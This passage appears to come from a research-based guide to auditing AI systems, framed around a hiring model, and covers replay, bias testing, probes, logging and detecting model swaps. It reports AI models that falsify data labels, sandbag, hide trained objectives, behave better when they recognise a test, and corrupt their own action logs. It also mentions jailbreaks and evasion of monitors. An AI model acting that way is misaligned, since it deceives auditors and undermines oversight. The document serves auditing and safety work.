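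Exact matching leaves no tolerance in which to hide a forged step, but an auditor who checks only a sample of steps can still miss one. The run had 80,957 steps, and a typical step used 4.7 million tokens, enough for several thousand job applications. An auditor who repeated 300 random steps would have a 0.4% chance of catching a single forged one. Donaghy and colleagues hope that many volunteers will together check the whole run. That could work for a public model, but a company with confidential data would have to pay one auditor to repeat nearly the whole run.

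Large developers have their own reasons to make training repeatable. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a leading Chinese model, describes deterministic routines for training and use, with "minimal performance overhead". DeepSeek wanted them for debugging and stable training. A run that repeats exactly on DeepSeek's machines might not repeat exactly on an auditor's different chips, but an auditor could ask to re-run segments on the original cluster. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproducibility a "tractable engineering problem" and reports that developers have extended it to reinforcement learning. Repeating a reinforcement learning run would show that the developer used the scoring method it declared, but not whether that method was sensible.

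### Records from around the run

A perfect replay covers only one training run, but a finished model usually depends on decisions made outside that run. Cesarano and Monperrus note that nobody can reconstruct a trained model's history afterwards, so the developer has to record those decisions as it makes them.

The most basic records an auditor needs are the exact training code and settings and the versions of the libraries and GPU drivers, since an update to any of these can change the weights. Gensyn's account describes other things that can happen during training. Stops and restarts split its run into seven pieces, and a safety rule skipped ten steps. In an earlier run, a bug had set part of the training signal to zero, which led the team to change the model's design. Someone who replayed only the released run would see the new design but not the reason for it.

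The record also has to cover every stage of training. After the first large training run, developers often fine-tune a model on a narrower task, train it on people's preferences, merge it with other models, or train it to imitate a larger one. Suppose the hiring company trained a large model on its clients' past decisions and a smaller one to imitate the large model's rankings. The smaller model's log would contain no hiring decisions, and a replay would match it perfectly. The auditor would have to ask for the larger model's records to find the problem. This is why Jia and colleagues require a separate proof for any model used as a starting point, and the same rule should apply to models that supply training examples.

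The reward function, which scores a model's outputs in reinforcement learning, can hide the same problem. If the company rewarded its model for ranking applicants as recruiters had ranked them, it would be using past decisions without listing them as training data. An auditor therefore needs the reward function's code, the instructions given to any human raters, the training records of any model that assigned scores, and the dates of any changes to these.

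Records of computing use help auditors check whether the list of runs is complete. Gensyn's 48 GPUs trained for 27.8 days, or about 32,000 GPU-hours. If a developer's cloud provider billed it for 50,000 GPU-hours for a run of that size, the auditor would ask what the rest were for. There may be an innocent explanation, such as failed experiments. The developer would find it harder to falsify another company's bill than its own log. However, the bill can't reveal a small amount of extra fine-tuning, because ordinary variation in computing use would hide it.

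Finally, the auditor needs to know why the developer stopped a run, continued it or chose one checkpoint over another, and what test results the developer had at the time. Suppose a model that treats groups unequally has a 5% chance of passing the company's fairness test by luck. If the company trains 20 such models independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The company could then release a model that passed, with a complete and truthful record of that model's training. The auditor would need the records of the other 19 to see that the pass is weak evidence of fairness.

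## Testing a trained model: what each kind of access reveals

The hiring company's third claim was that its model treats groups of applicants alike. Records of data and training can't settle this. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues point out in *Auditing AI* that one dataset can produce both discriminatory and non-discriminatory hiring models, depending on how the developer uses it. They compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car, because the auditor sees how the whole product performs without inspecting each part. The method works well for detecting average differences between groups, but it is much weaker at finding rare failures and relies on the company to supply genuine answers.

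### What repeated queries can show

Suppose an auditor submits applications from 100 men and 100 women, and the model shortlists 30 of the men and 24 of the women. The impact ratio, which bias audits report under New York City's law on hiring tools, is the lower selection rate divided by the higher one. Here it is 24% ÷ 30% = 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule.

A different 200 applications would have given a somewhat different result. The standard error measures how much the gap between the two rates typically varies from sample to sample. For *n* applicants in each group it is

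√(0.30 × 0.70 / *n* + 0.24 × 0.76 / *n*).

The true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the measured one, which gives these 95% ranges:

| Applicants per group | Standard error of the gap | Plausible gap | Plausible impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.3 points | −6 to 18 points | 0.51 to 1.27 |
| 2,500 | 1.3 points | 3.5 to 8.5 points | 0.73 to 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 points | 4.8 to 7.2 points | 0.76 to 0.84 |

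With 100 applicants per group, the auditor can't rule out that the model favours women. With 2,500 per group, the auditor can be confident that it favours men but still can't tell whether the ratio is above or below 0.8. Readers can't see this uncertainty if the audit report gives the ratio without its range.

An auditor can learn more from each query by submitting applications in pairs that are identical except for the name. Suppose the model gives both applications the same result in 92 of 100 pairs, shortlists only the man in seven, and shortlists only the woman in one. The gap is again 6 points, but its standard error is now 2.8 points, because differences between applicants no longer add noise. However, the test measures only the effect of the name. A model that marks down breaks in employment would pass, since both applications in a pair contain the same breaks, even if it shortlists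 far fewer women in real use.

Testing a claim that something never happens takes a much larger sample. Suppose the company claims that its model never marks down an applicant for mentioning a disability, and the auditor finds no failures in 3,000 trials. By the rule of three, which uses the same arithmetic as sampling a corpus, there is a 5% chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials if the true failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean trials, the rate could therefore still be about 0.1%, or 1,000 failures among a million such applicants. This bound holds only if the trials are a random sample of the applications the model will receive, and it doesn't rule out a failure that only one unusual phrase triggers.

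OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. At that rate, a test of 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of missing the behavior. A test of that size was plenty to detect it in the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, which falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs.

### The argument for looking inside

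A model has so many possible inputs that a black-box auditor can try only those that seem relevant. Casper and colleagues argue that this makes the method unreliable for finding failures that ordinary test sets miss, such as backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety rules). The auditor also can't distinguish the model's behavior from that of the software around it. If the hiring company added a rule that evens out the shortlist after the model scores everyone, the auditor would see equal rates and might wrongly credit the model.

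With white-box access, an auditor can search for failures systematically using gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each number in the input changed slightly. A program computes the gradients, shifts the input in the direction that makes the output worse, and repeats until the model fails. This works best on images and is harder on text because a program can't change a word by a tiny amount, although researchers have found workable approximations. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on closed models came from running such a search on an open model and reusing the result.

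White-box access also lets auditors fine-tune a model, which can bring back abilities its developer trained it not to show, sometimes with only a few new examples. Auditors can also study the model's internal activity. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. Black-box tests can only provide evidence against this by collecting conversations in which the chatbot didn't pander. If a classifier can't distinguish conservative users from liberal ones using the chatbot's internal activity, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't pander, because it can hardly adapt to a difference it does not represent.

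An auditor could run the same check on the hiring model for applicants' sex, but either result can mislead. The classifier may miss information that a better one could find, and the model may represent an applicant's sex without using it in the score.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access is the minimum needed for an informative audit. Black-box testing works on any type of model and shows how the system actually behaves. Wider access brings extra risks for the company, so on this view auditors should have to justify it for each audit. Google went further in 2021 while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

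### Measuring what access adds

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) studied the dispute experimentally. (Cen also co-wrote the defence of black-box access.) In place of a human auditor, they used a probe, a small neural network trained to carry out one audit task. They varied three resources: how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries it got, and its size, which represented the auditor's computing power.

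Access ranged from the model's answer alone, to the numerical score behind the answer, to the model's hidden layers. A neural network processes an input in a series of steps, and each hidden layer is the list of numbers that one step passes to the next.

| Audit task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe |
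| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to the score and hidden layers |
| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights | Access to one hidden layer |

In the first task, the gap was the difference between the model's average predictions for two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, except with the smallest probes. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, because an auditor can estimate the gap from the model's outputs alone.

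So if "alike" means similar selection rates, an auditor of the hiring model should ask for thousands of queries before asking for its weights. But the experiment tests only part of Casper and colleagues' argument. Its highest level of access excluded gradients, fine-tuning and training records, and none of the classifiers in the first task was designed to deceive the probe.

### Manipulated answers

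A company is fairwashing when it makes an unfair system look fair to an auditor. Suppose the hiring model actually shortlists 30% of men and 18% of women, and the company knows which 5,000 test applications the auditor will submit. If the company changes the answers for 150 of the 2,500 women from rejected to shortlisted, the women's rate rises to 24% and the impact ratio to 0.8. Every figure in the audit report would then be correct for the answers the auditor received.

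Goyal and colleagues' second task simulated a related trick, in which the developer receives one query but returns the model's response to a different input, chosen so that the prediction flips but still looks plausible. The probe classifies each response as honest or manipulated. They score it by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC of the membership tests. Here AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a random manipulated response a higher suspicion score than a random honest one.

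The probe scored about 0.5 when it saw only predictions, no better than guessing, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding the numerical score behind each prediction raised this by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer added another 0.06, and the first hidden layer added 0.05. The first layer probably helps because it is closest to the input and so retains details of the query that later layers lose. With all of this access, the average was only about 0.7, although that average includes very small samples and probes.

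The hidden layers exposed this trick because they held values from a different application than the one the auditor sent. They would not expose a company that ran a second, fairer model just for the audit, because that model's internal values would match the auditor's applications. To catch this, the auditor needs the hash comparison from the company's fourth claim, that employers use the version it tested. Auditors can also make fairwashing harder by keeping their test applications secret until the last moment, sending them through an ordinary customer's account, and comparing the results with real applicants' scores.

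### Detecting lies

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used a public collection of honest and dishonest replies. In the main set, someone asks a language model whether a statement is true, and the model has hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. The probe receives the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

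| What the probe had | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

These AUROC figures are averages. Probes with access to one hidden layer and a hundred transcripts scored slightly higher than probes with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The value of access also depended on the model. Using only the reply text, the probes reached 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model, so an access rule that suits one developer's model may be too weak for another's.

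The probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one kind of new lie, a model denied knowing the answer to a question from a user with harmful intent. In another, a model under pressure chose a different answer from its usual one, and probes on two of the models did no better than guessing. More transcripts often made performance on the new lies slightly worse. The probes probably did worse on new lies because they had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to deceive, which is missing when a lie arises in another way.

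A high AUROC can also make a detector look more reliable than it is when lies are rare. For example, a detector might catch 90% of lies and wrongly flag 5% of honest replies. If 100 of 10,000 replies are lies, it flags 90 lies and 495 honest replies, so only about 15% of the flagged replies are lies. An auditor could use such a detector to choose which replies to examine more closely, but not to prove that any one of them was a lie.

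### Searching for hidden behaviour

In all three of these tasks, the auditor knows what to look for. Researchers study the harder case, in which the auditor doesn't, with auditing games. One team trains a model with a secret flaw and others try to find it. Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 with a model that had a hidden objective. According to a summary by Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the result can't show which mattered more.

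A larger comparison favoured black-box tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to admit it. An AI agent acted as the auditor and succeeded if one of its ten final guesses described the behaviour.

With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its best tool, which raised this to 58.0%, has a second AI model write many varied openings that the audited model then continues as plain text, outside the usual chat format. An auditor can use this tool without seeing the model's internals, but needs more access than a chat window provides. White-box tools helped on some of the easier models, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. However, one white-box tool, which pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty, lowered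 the overall rate to 22.3%.

These scores partly reflect the agent's skill. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often underused its tools or could not separate useful signals from noise. It also had no access to training data, unlike the successful team in Anthropic's game. The best tool's advantage depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With that tool, the agent found more than 80% of behaviours in models that had learned them from documents describing them. The advantage largely disappeared in models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing.

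Auditors also need to avoid flagging models that have nothing wrong with them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of auditors five models, some of which had been trained to hide their abilities in tests (sandbagging). The auditors classified only one of the five correctly and flagged all three models that were not sandbagging. When they were allowed to train the models, they classified two correctly.

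Training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, which supports Casper and colleagues' case for letting auditors fine-tune. But it sometimes improved honest models too, so fine-tuning is better for finding out what a model can do than for proving that it was sandbagging. Five models are too few to estimate how often auditors would fail in general.

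### Models that recognise a test

A model that can recognise a test may behave differently in it, even if nobody trained it to. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. It is unlikely to matter for a small model that only scores applications, but a hiring tool built on a general language model might recognise that it is being tested if it is given a batch of obviously invented applicants.

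Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured the ability directly in *EvalDetectBench* by giving 12 language models 746 records of chats and coding sessions and asking which came from tests and which from real use. Other researchers count how often a model appears to recognize a test while taking it. Apollo looked for this recognition in the written reasoning that GPT-6 Astra produces before it answers. Anthropic uses an AI investigator that can read a model's internal activity, and counts the transcripts in which signs of test recognition are linked to a concrete choice. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares the results for recent models.

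| What the researchers measured | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Telling tests from real use | Lowest AUROC: 0.76, for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro; highest: 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6 | Li and colleagues |
| Recognition stated in Apollo's tests | GPT-5.5: 27.7%; GPT-6 Astra: 41.1%, or 50.6% at its highest reasoning setting | OpenAI |
| Recognition stated in simulated coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.8%; GPT-6 Astra: 9.6% | OpenAI |
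| Internal signs linked to a choice | Claude Opus 5: 32%; Mythos 5.1: 35%; Opus 5.5: 36%; Mythos 5.2: 43% | cheema |

The rows measure different things, so figures from different rows are not comparable. Within each row, newer models generally score higher. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in every family of closed models they tested, and developers have since released several newer models.

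Counting how often a model says it is being tested gives a minimum for how often it recognizes a test, because models don't always say so when they do. Anthropic acknowledged this about its Mythos 5 model in June 2026. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use a model's internal activity to tell test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 for each of the six models studied.

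The evidence on how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that mentioned a test behaved much as they otherwise would. A quick experiment by peralice (2026), reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large effect in one model. To a task that tempts models to cheat, peralice added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single task. If it holds up, older findings that recognition matters little may not apply to the newest models.

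Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges, and in some runs the model attacked targets outside the permitted scope. In its reasoning, the model often considered that the environment might be simulated. The institute notes that if the model attacked only because it had correctly worked this out, the result is weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. Auditors therefore can't correct for test recognition by assuming that every model is worse than its test results.

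OpenAI tried to check whether GPT-6 Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated coding work because it recognised that it was being tested. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour. When OpenAI excluded every case in which either model had mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57%. The cases in which a model mentioned a test therefore don't account for the improvement, but Astra could still have recognised tests without saying so.

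Apollo drew a more cautious conclusion from its own tests. GPT-6 Astra mentioned evaluation so often, and Apollo had only three days, so Apollo said the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

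White-box access partly solves this problem. The same paper describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted the model's internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. But they knew in advance how the model's behaviour should change, which an auditor of a commercial model would not.

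Auditors may also reveal who they are to the model they are testing. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *user awareness in frontier models*, found that models can behave differently when they identify the user as a particular AI researcher or as someone from certain AI organisations. Claude Sonnet 5 and other models could be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests from these users and report less confidence in their own behaviour. Some software shows the model the user's email address, and models can recognise some authors by their writing style.

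Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that these effects were small on average. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the researchers, told him that older models sometimes showed in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, but that this is no longer visible in newer models. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't appear to expect a check. Steinhardt is not convinced by random sampling of real conversations, because it can't reveal new problems before they happen.

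## Keeping a system auditable after it is deployed

The hiring company's fourth claim, that employers use the same version of the model it tested, can be true on the day of the audit and false a week later.

### Why an audit expires

Comparing hashes of the weights would miss some important changes. In 2025, the version of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X ran three times with an altered system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that two of the changes were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update. The same year, infrastructure bugs degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) notes that the bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they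 affected 16% of requests to one model.

The people and data around a system change too. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that users adapt to a system's outputs and find uses for it that nobody planned. Applicants might learn which phrases the hiring model rewards, for example. An audit report should therefore list the changes that require a new check:

| Change | Example | What the auditor should repeat |
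|---|---|---|
| New weights | The company retrains the model on recent applications | Training checks and all tests of behaviour |
| New instructions or settings | An employer raises the cut-off score for an interview | Selection rates for each group |
| New tool or data source | The model starts reading applicants' public profiles | Data checks and group tests |
| New use | An employer uses a model tested on office jobs to hire nurses | Group tests on nursing applications |
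| Drift | The shortlisted share falls sharply although nobody changed the system | Group tests on recent applications |

### What a decision log must hold

If an applicant complains in September about a rejection in June, an auditor has to reconstruct that one decision. A usable log entry might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 June, 09:14:07 |
| Input | Application 4471, with its hash |
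| Model and configuration | Hash of the weights, software version 3.2, prompt version 8, cut-off 70 |
| Retrieved material | Job description, version 4 |
| Output | Score 62, ranked 41st of 180 |
| Human action | Recruiter rejected everyone below 70 at 11:30 without opening application 4471 |

With this entry, the auditor can load the recorded version and score the application again. The score should match, apart from small rounding differences. The last field matters because the employer may say that a recruiter makes every decision. Here the recruiter rejected the applicant based only on the model's score.

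The log also has to record how the configuration came about. *Statement 4* of the Australian government's AI technical standard suggests recording who modified a system, under what authority and why. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, 2026) proposes a single ledger that links technical records to approvals and waivers. An auditor could then see who approved prompt version 8 and whether that person had its test results.

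### A log that exposes changes

A company that keeps its own log could alter an embarrassing entry before the auditor arrives. A hash chain makes this detectable. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a control system for AI agents, uses one that works as follows:

1. The software numbers each entry and computes a hash from the entry's contents, its number and the previous entry's hash. For entry 500, this is *h*₅₀₀ = SHA-256(*h*₄₉₉, 500, contents).
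2. It stores the new hash with the entry and uses it in the next one.
3. At intervals, the company deposits the latest hash somewhere it cannot alter it.
4. The auditor later recomputes every hash from the first entry onwards and compares the result with the deposited hash.

If someone changes the score in entry 500, its hash no longer matches. If someone deletes the entry, the auditor finds a gap in the numbering and a broken link. The company could recompute all the later hashes to hide the change, but the last hash would then differ from the deposited one.

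*AuthGuard-R* (2026) warns that a hash chain alone does not stop someone from replacing the whole log with a new one, which is why the operator must also deposit a hash of the log elsewhere. An operator that does this every midnight can still rewrite the current day's entries, so the paper suggests that high-risk systems deposit a hash after every privileged action. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists several places for the deposit, including timestamping services and public append-only logs. It notes that using a log the operator controls still requires outsiders to trust the operator.

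A tamper-evident log does not reveal an event that the software never recorded. If the software leaves out the 501st applicant and gives the number 501 to the next one, the hash chain is still unbroken. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which proposes a tamper-evident log for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the problem by making a coding agent's software falsify its own record as it ran. The software left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model never wrote in another 14. All 28 records passed the hash-chain check.

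To find missing entries, an auditor needs a second record that the company does not write. If the employer's recruitment website received 1,000 applications and the company's log contains 996, the auditor can ask about the other four. The auditor should also look for log entries with no matching application, since these may be invented.

### Has the provider swapped the model?

If the hiring company sends applications to a general-purpose model through another firm's interface, neither the company nor its auditor can hash the weights. The provider could save money by answering with a smaller model or a quantized (lower-precision) copy.

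In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected answers from a commercial interface and from a trusted copy of the model, then tested whether the two sets differed more than chance would explain. Eleven of 31 commercial interfaces to Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined how well such tests work when a provider tries to avoid detection:

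| Test | Result | How a provider can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise a model's writing | 49% to 52% accuracy on quantized copies, no better than guessing | Use a quantized copy |
| Ask the model what it is | It names its family, but not reliably its size or precision | Tell it in the system prompt to give another name |
| Compare sets of answers, as Gao and colleagues did | Detects a quantized copy of a larger model, but rarely of a smaller one | Use the substitute for only a fifth of requests |
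| Compare benchmark scores | 78.2% for a Llama model and 77.8% for its quantized copy | Recognise benchmark questions and send them to the real model |
| Compare token probabilities | The strongest signal, though it varies with hardware and software | Withhold the probabilities |

Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test reliably catches a provider determined to hide which model it is using. They saw more promise in secure hardware that can prove which model produced a response.

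Many sellers may not be that careful. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial resellers of access to well-known models and found 17 such services used across 187 research papers. They tested 24 model interfaces from three of the services, and 11 failed a check that identifies models from their answers. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official interface and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues treat a failed check as evidence, but not proof, that a reseller substituted a different model, and they note that an interface that passes could change later.

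A newer test takes few resources, so it can be repeated often. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses five simple questions that each ask the model to choose from a fixed set, such as numbers or colours. Each model tends to favour certain answers. For example, the real model might choose the number 7 in 800 of 1,000 trials, while a suspect service chooses it in 25 of 50. If both ran the same model with the same settings, a gap that large would occur less than once in a million tests.

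Miao and colleagues ask each of the five questions 50 times and combine the results. They tried every pairing of 16 current models. For the four models they analysed in most detail, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost less than five cents. However, it also reacts to changes in settings. Adding an instruction to answer in lowercase raised an alarm in at least 99% of tests of one DeepSeek model, even though the model was the same. This alarm is useful to the hiring company's auditor, because a changed prompt also means that employers are not using the tested version, but it would not justify accusing the provider of swapping models.

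An auditor without a trusted copy of the model can still check whether an interface has changed since the last test. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 interfaces every hour and recorded the probabilities of the first token in the reply. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes. They asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, but none confirmed one. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, this monitoring would cost $0.14 a year per interface. It requires an interface that returns probabilities, and only 23% of those they could reach on a large marketplace did.

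Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues removed that requirement. They look for inputs where a model's two most likely first words are almost tied, so even a small change to the weights can make one of the answers disappear. They checked 53 interfaces daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a provider's public notice that it had replaced a Mistral model with an entirely different one. A provider that recognises these queries could still hide a change by answering them with the old model.

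### Records for AI agents

An AI agent may read files, send emails and call other programs many times during one task, so its log needs an entry for every action. Zhao and colleagues describe an agent whose signed log lists three emails, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. People may also use that account, so the auditor cannot tell who sent the fourth. To avoid this, each agent needs its own identifier, and each action needs a reference number that appears in every system it passes through.

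Delegation between agents makes their actions harder to trace. A recruiter might ask a hiring agent to arrange interviews, and that agent might pass the job to a calendar agent that emails 40 applicants. The auditor has to trace each email back to a person's permission. A separate approval server, as in the earlier email example, can record that permission. One approval can cover all 40 emails, so the recruiter doesn't end up confirming each one without reading it. Zhao and colleagues leave open who is responsible when agents delegate to one another.

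The program that runs an AI agent, called a framework, currently tends to write the only record of what the agent does. Dai and colleagues examined 16 frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Records are also sometimes incomplete even when no one intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, omitted some of the model's attempted actions from its records in 19 of 28 runs, with no indication that anything was missing.

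Someone also has to read the records. If an agent completes 1,000 tasks a day and each record takes five minutes to read, reading them all would take about 17 full-time staff. Auditors could use an AI model to read them, but Dai and colleagues found this unreliable. One model caught 49% of altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of genuine ones. Another caught 85% but wrongly flagged 42%. Human readers, deciding by majority in groups of three, caught 37%.

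A second record worked much better. Dai and colleagues logged the processes the agent started and its traffic with the model, using software the agent could not alter. A program then compared this log with the agent's own record. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the program caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 genuine records. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so the results may not hold for agents that work for days. The comparison shows only whether the agent's record is accurate, so someone still has to judge whether the actions were acceptable.

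### Privacy and storage

A log detailed enough to reconstruct a hiring decision contains the applicant's work history and perhaps their health information. The company can encrypt this material, deposit only hashes with outsiders, and let the auditor decrypt the relevant entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* supports this kind of disclosure for individual events.

*aiAuthZ* allows deletion from a log that nobody may alter by computing each entry's hash from the decision and a hash of the contents, instead of from the encrypted contents. After a set period, the software erases the contents, keeps the hashes and the decision, and logs the erasure. The chain still verifies, but the auditor can then confirm only that the company rejected application 4471, and can no longer rescore it. The company should therefore keep the contents at least until the applicant's deadline to complain has passed. Each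 hash also needs a random number, as in a cryptographic commitment, and the company should erase that number with the contents.

A scoring model's log needs little storage. A million entries of 20 kilobytes each take up 20 gigabytes. Agents produce more data. In Dai and colleagues' test, the second log took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it was used to check, mainly because two of the agents rewrote their whole record at every step and the researchers kept each copy. The information needed for the check took up only 1.08 times as much space as the records.

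### Continuous or periodic audits

Vadlamani and colleagues argue that auditors should monitor deployed systems continuously and estimate the risk that a system is breaking a requirement. A yearly audit of the hiring model could miss an unfair update for almost twelve months, and employers might reject thousands of people in that time.

Testing more often produces more false alarms. If an auditor runs a test every week with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. Lowering the weekly chance to 0.1% cuts the yearly chance to about 5%, but the test then needs more data to detect a small problem. Some problems don't show up in weekly data. For example, an employer that uses a model to screen applicants never learns how well the rejected applicants would have done the job, so the auditor can monitor selection rates but not whether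 the model was right about those applicants.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues mention a project that ran standard benchmarks on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. They propose running their much cheaper test first and investigating more fully when it detects a change. This approach also suits the hiring model, as long as the auditor repeats the full audit at fixed intervals. The cheaper test detects only changes to the system, so it would miss a change in who applies.

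### What the developer and the employer each have to keep

The company that supplies the hiring system holds the weights, the test results and the history of software changes. The employer sets the cut-off score and knows what its recruiters did with the scores. An auditor who sees only the supplier's records could confirm that employers use the tested version, but not that a recruiter read any applications. Both the supplier and the employer need to log the same application number and system version so that the auditor can match their records.

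The employer has to get access to the company's half by contract, ideally before it buys. The law firm Pinsent Masons, writing for financial companies, recommends contract terms that require the supplier to provide logs and reports, repeat its own audits and fix problems that an audit finds. A customer that commissions its own system can also specify the logging, but one that buys a finished product has less influence over its design and must rely more on checks before purchase.

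For the hiring model, the employer should also require notice before the company changes the weights, the prompt or the data sources, because each change requires a new check. If the company relies on another firm's general model, it needs the same promise from that firm. Otherwise it may not learn of a change in time to tell the employer.

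## Giving auditors inside access under contract

Most of the checks described so far need something that only the company has, such as its training logs, its weights, or an employee who can explain them. A company can give an auditor access to these without making them public, under a contract that sets what the auditor may see, take away and publish. Companies often resist, partly to protect trade secrets and partly because every extra person with access is a security risk.

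### What a company stands to lose

| What might leak | Harm |
|---|---|
| Weights | Whoever has them can run the model for free and fine-tune away its safety training |
| Code | A competitor can copy it, and an attacker can search it for flaws |
| Data | Job applicants lose their privacy, and the company may break its contracts with clients |
| Training methods | A competitor can skip years of failed experiments |
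| Security details | An attacker learns where the weights are and what the monitoring misses |

Weights and training methods need different protection. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If the company limits outgoing traffic to 100 megabits per second, copying the model out takes about 44 hours, which gives the company time to notice. But a valuable training method may fit in one sentence, which an auditor who has read it will remember after leaving.

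Even a company that refuses all inside access leaks some information through its public product. Goyal and colleagues note that people with ordinary query access have worked out technical characteristics of models, extracted training data, found jailbreaks, and trained rival models on the outputs (distillation). A competitor of the hiring company could open an account, submit 100,000 invented applications and train its own model on the scores. An auditor with the same kind of account adds little to that risk. The company has a stronger objection to giving auditors something customers don't get, such as the probabilities behind each answer, which make a model easier to copy.

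Attackers can also target the auditor. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates the most advanced AI models, receives confidential information from several developers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its servers and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. The stolen key worked only for public models and the attempt in May failed, so METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information. It treated both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security. A company can avoid this risk by keeping the material on its own machines and having the auditor work there.

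### The companies' case for limits

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, argues that outside assessments complement a company's own safety work but do not replace it, because internal teams know their systems best. It adds that repeating a company's tests takes a lot of time and computing power, that some tests rely on confidential methods or on infrastructure the company can't share securely, and that few outside organisations can do the work both rigorously and securely. The Forum therefore describes developers as choosing when to bring in assessors and how much to show them, according to the risk and the assessors' qualifications.

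These practical problems are real, but they don't show that the choice should be left to the developer. A developer that controls the timing can avoid an audit when it expects a bad result. The shortage of secure auditors is a good reason to vet auditors, but not to refuse one who passes.

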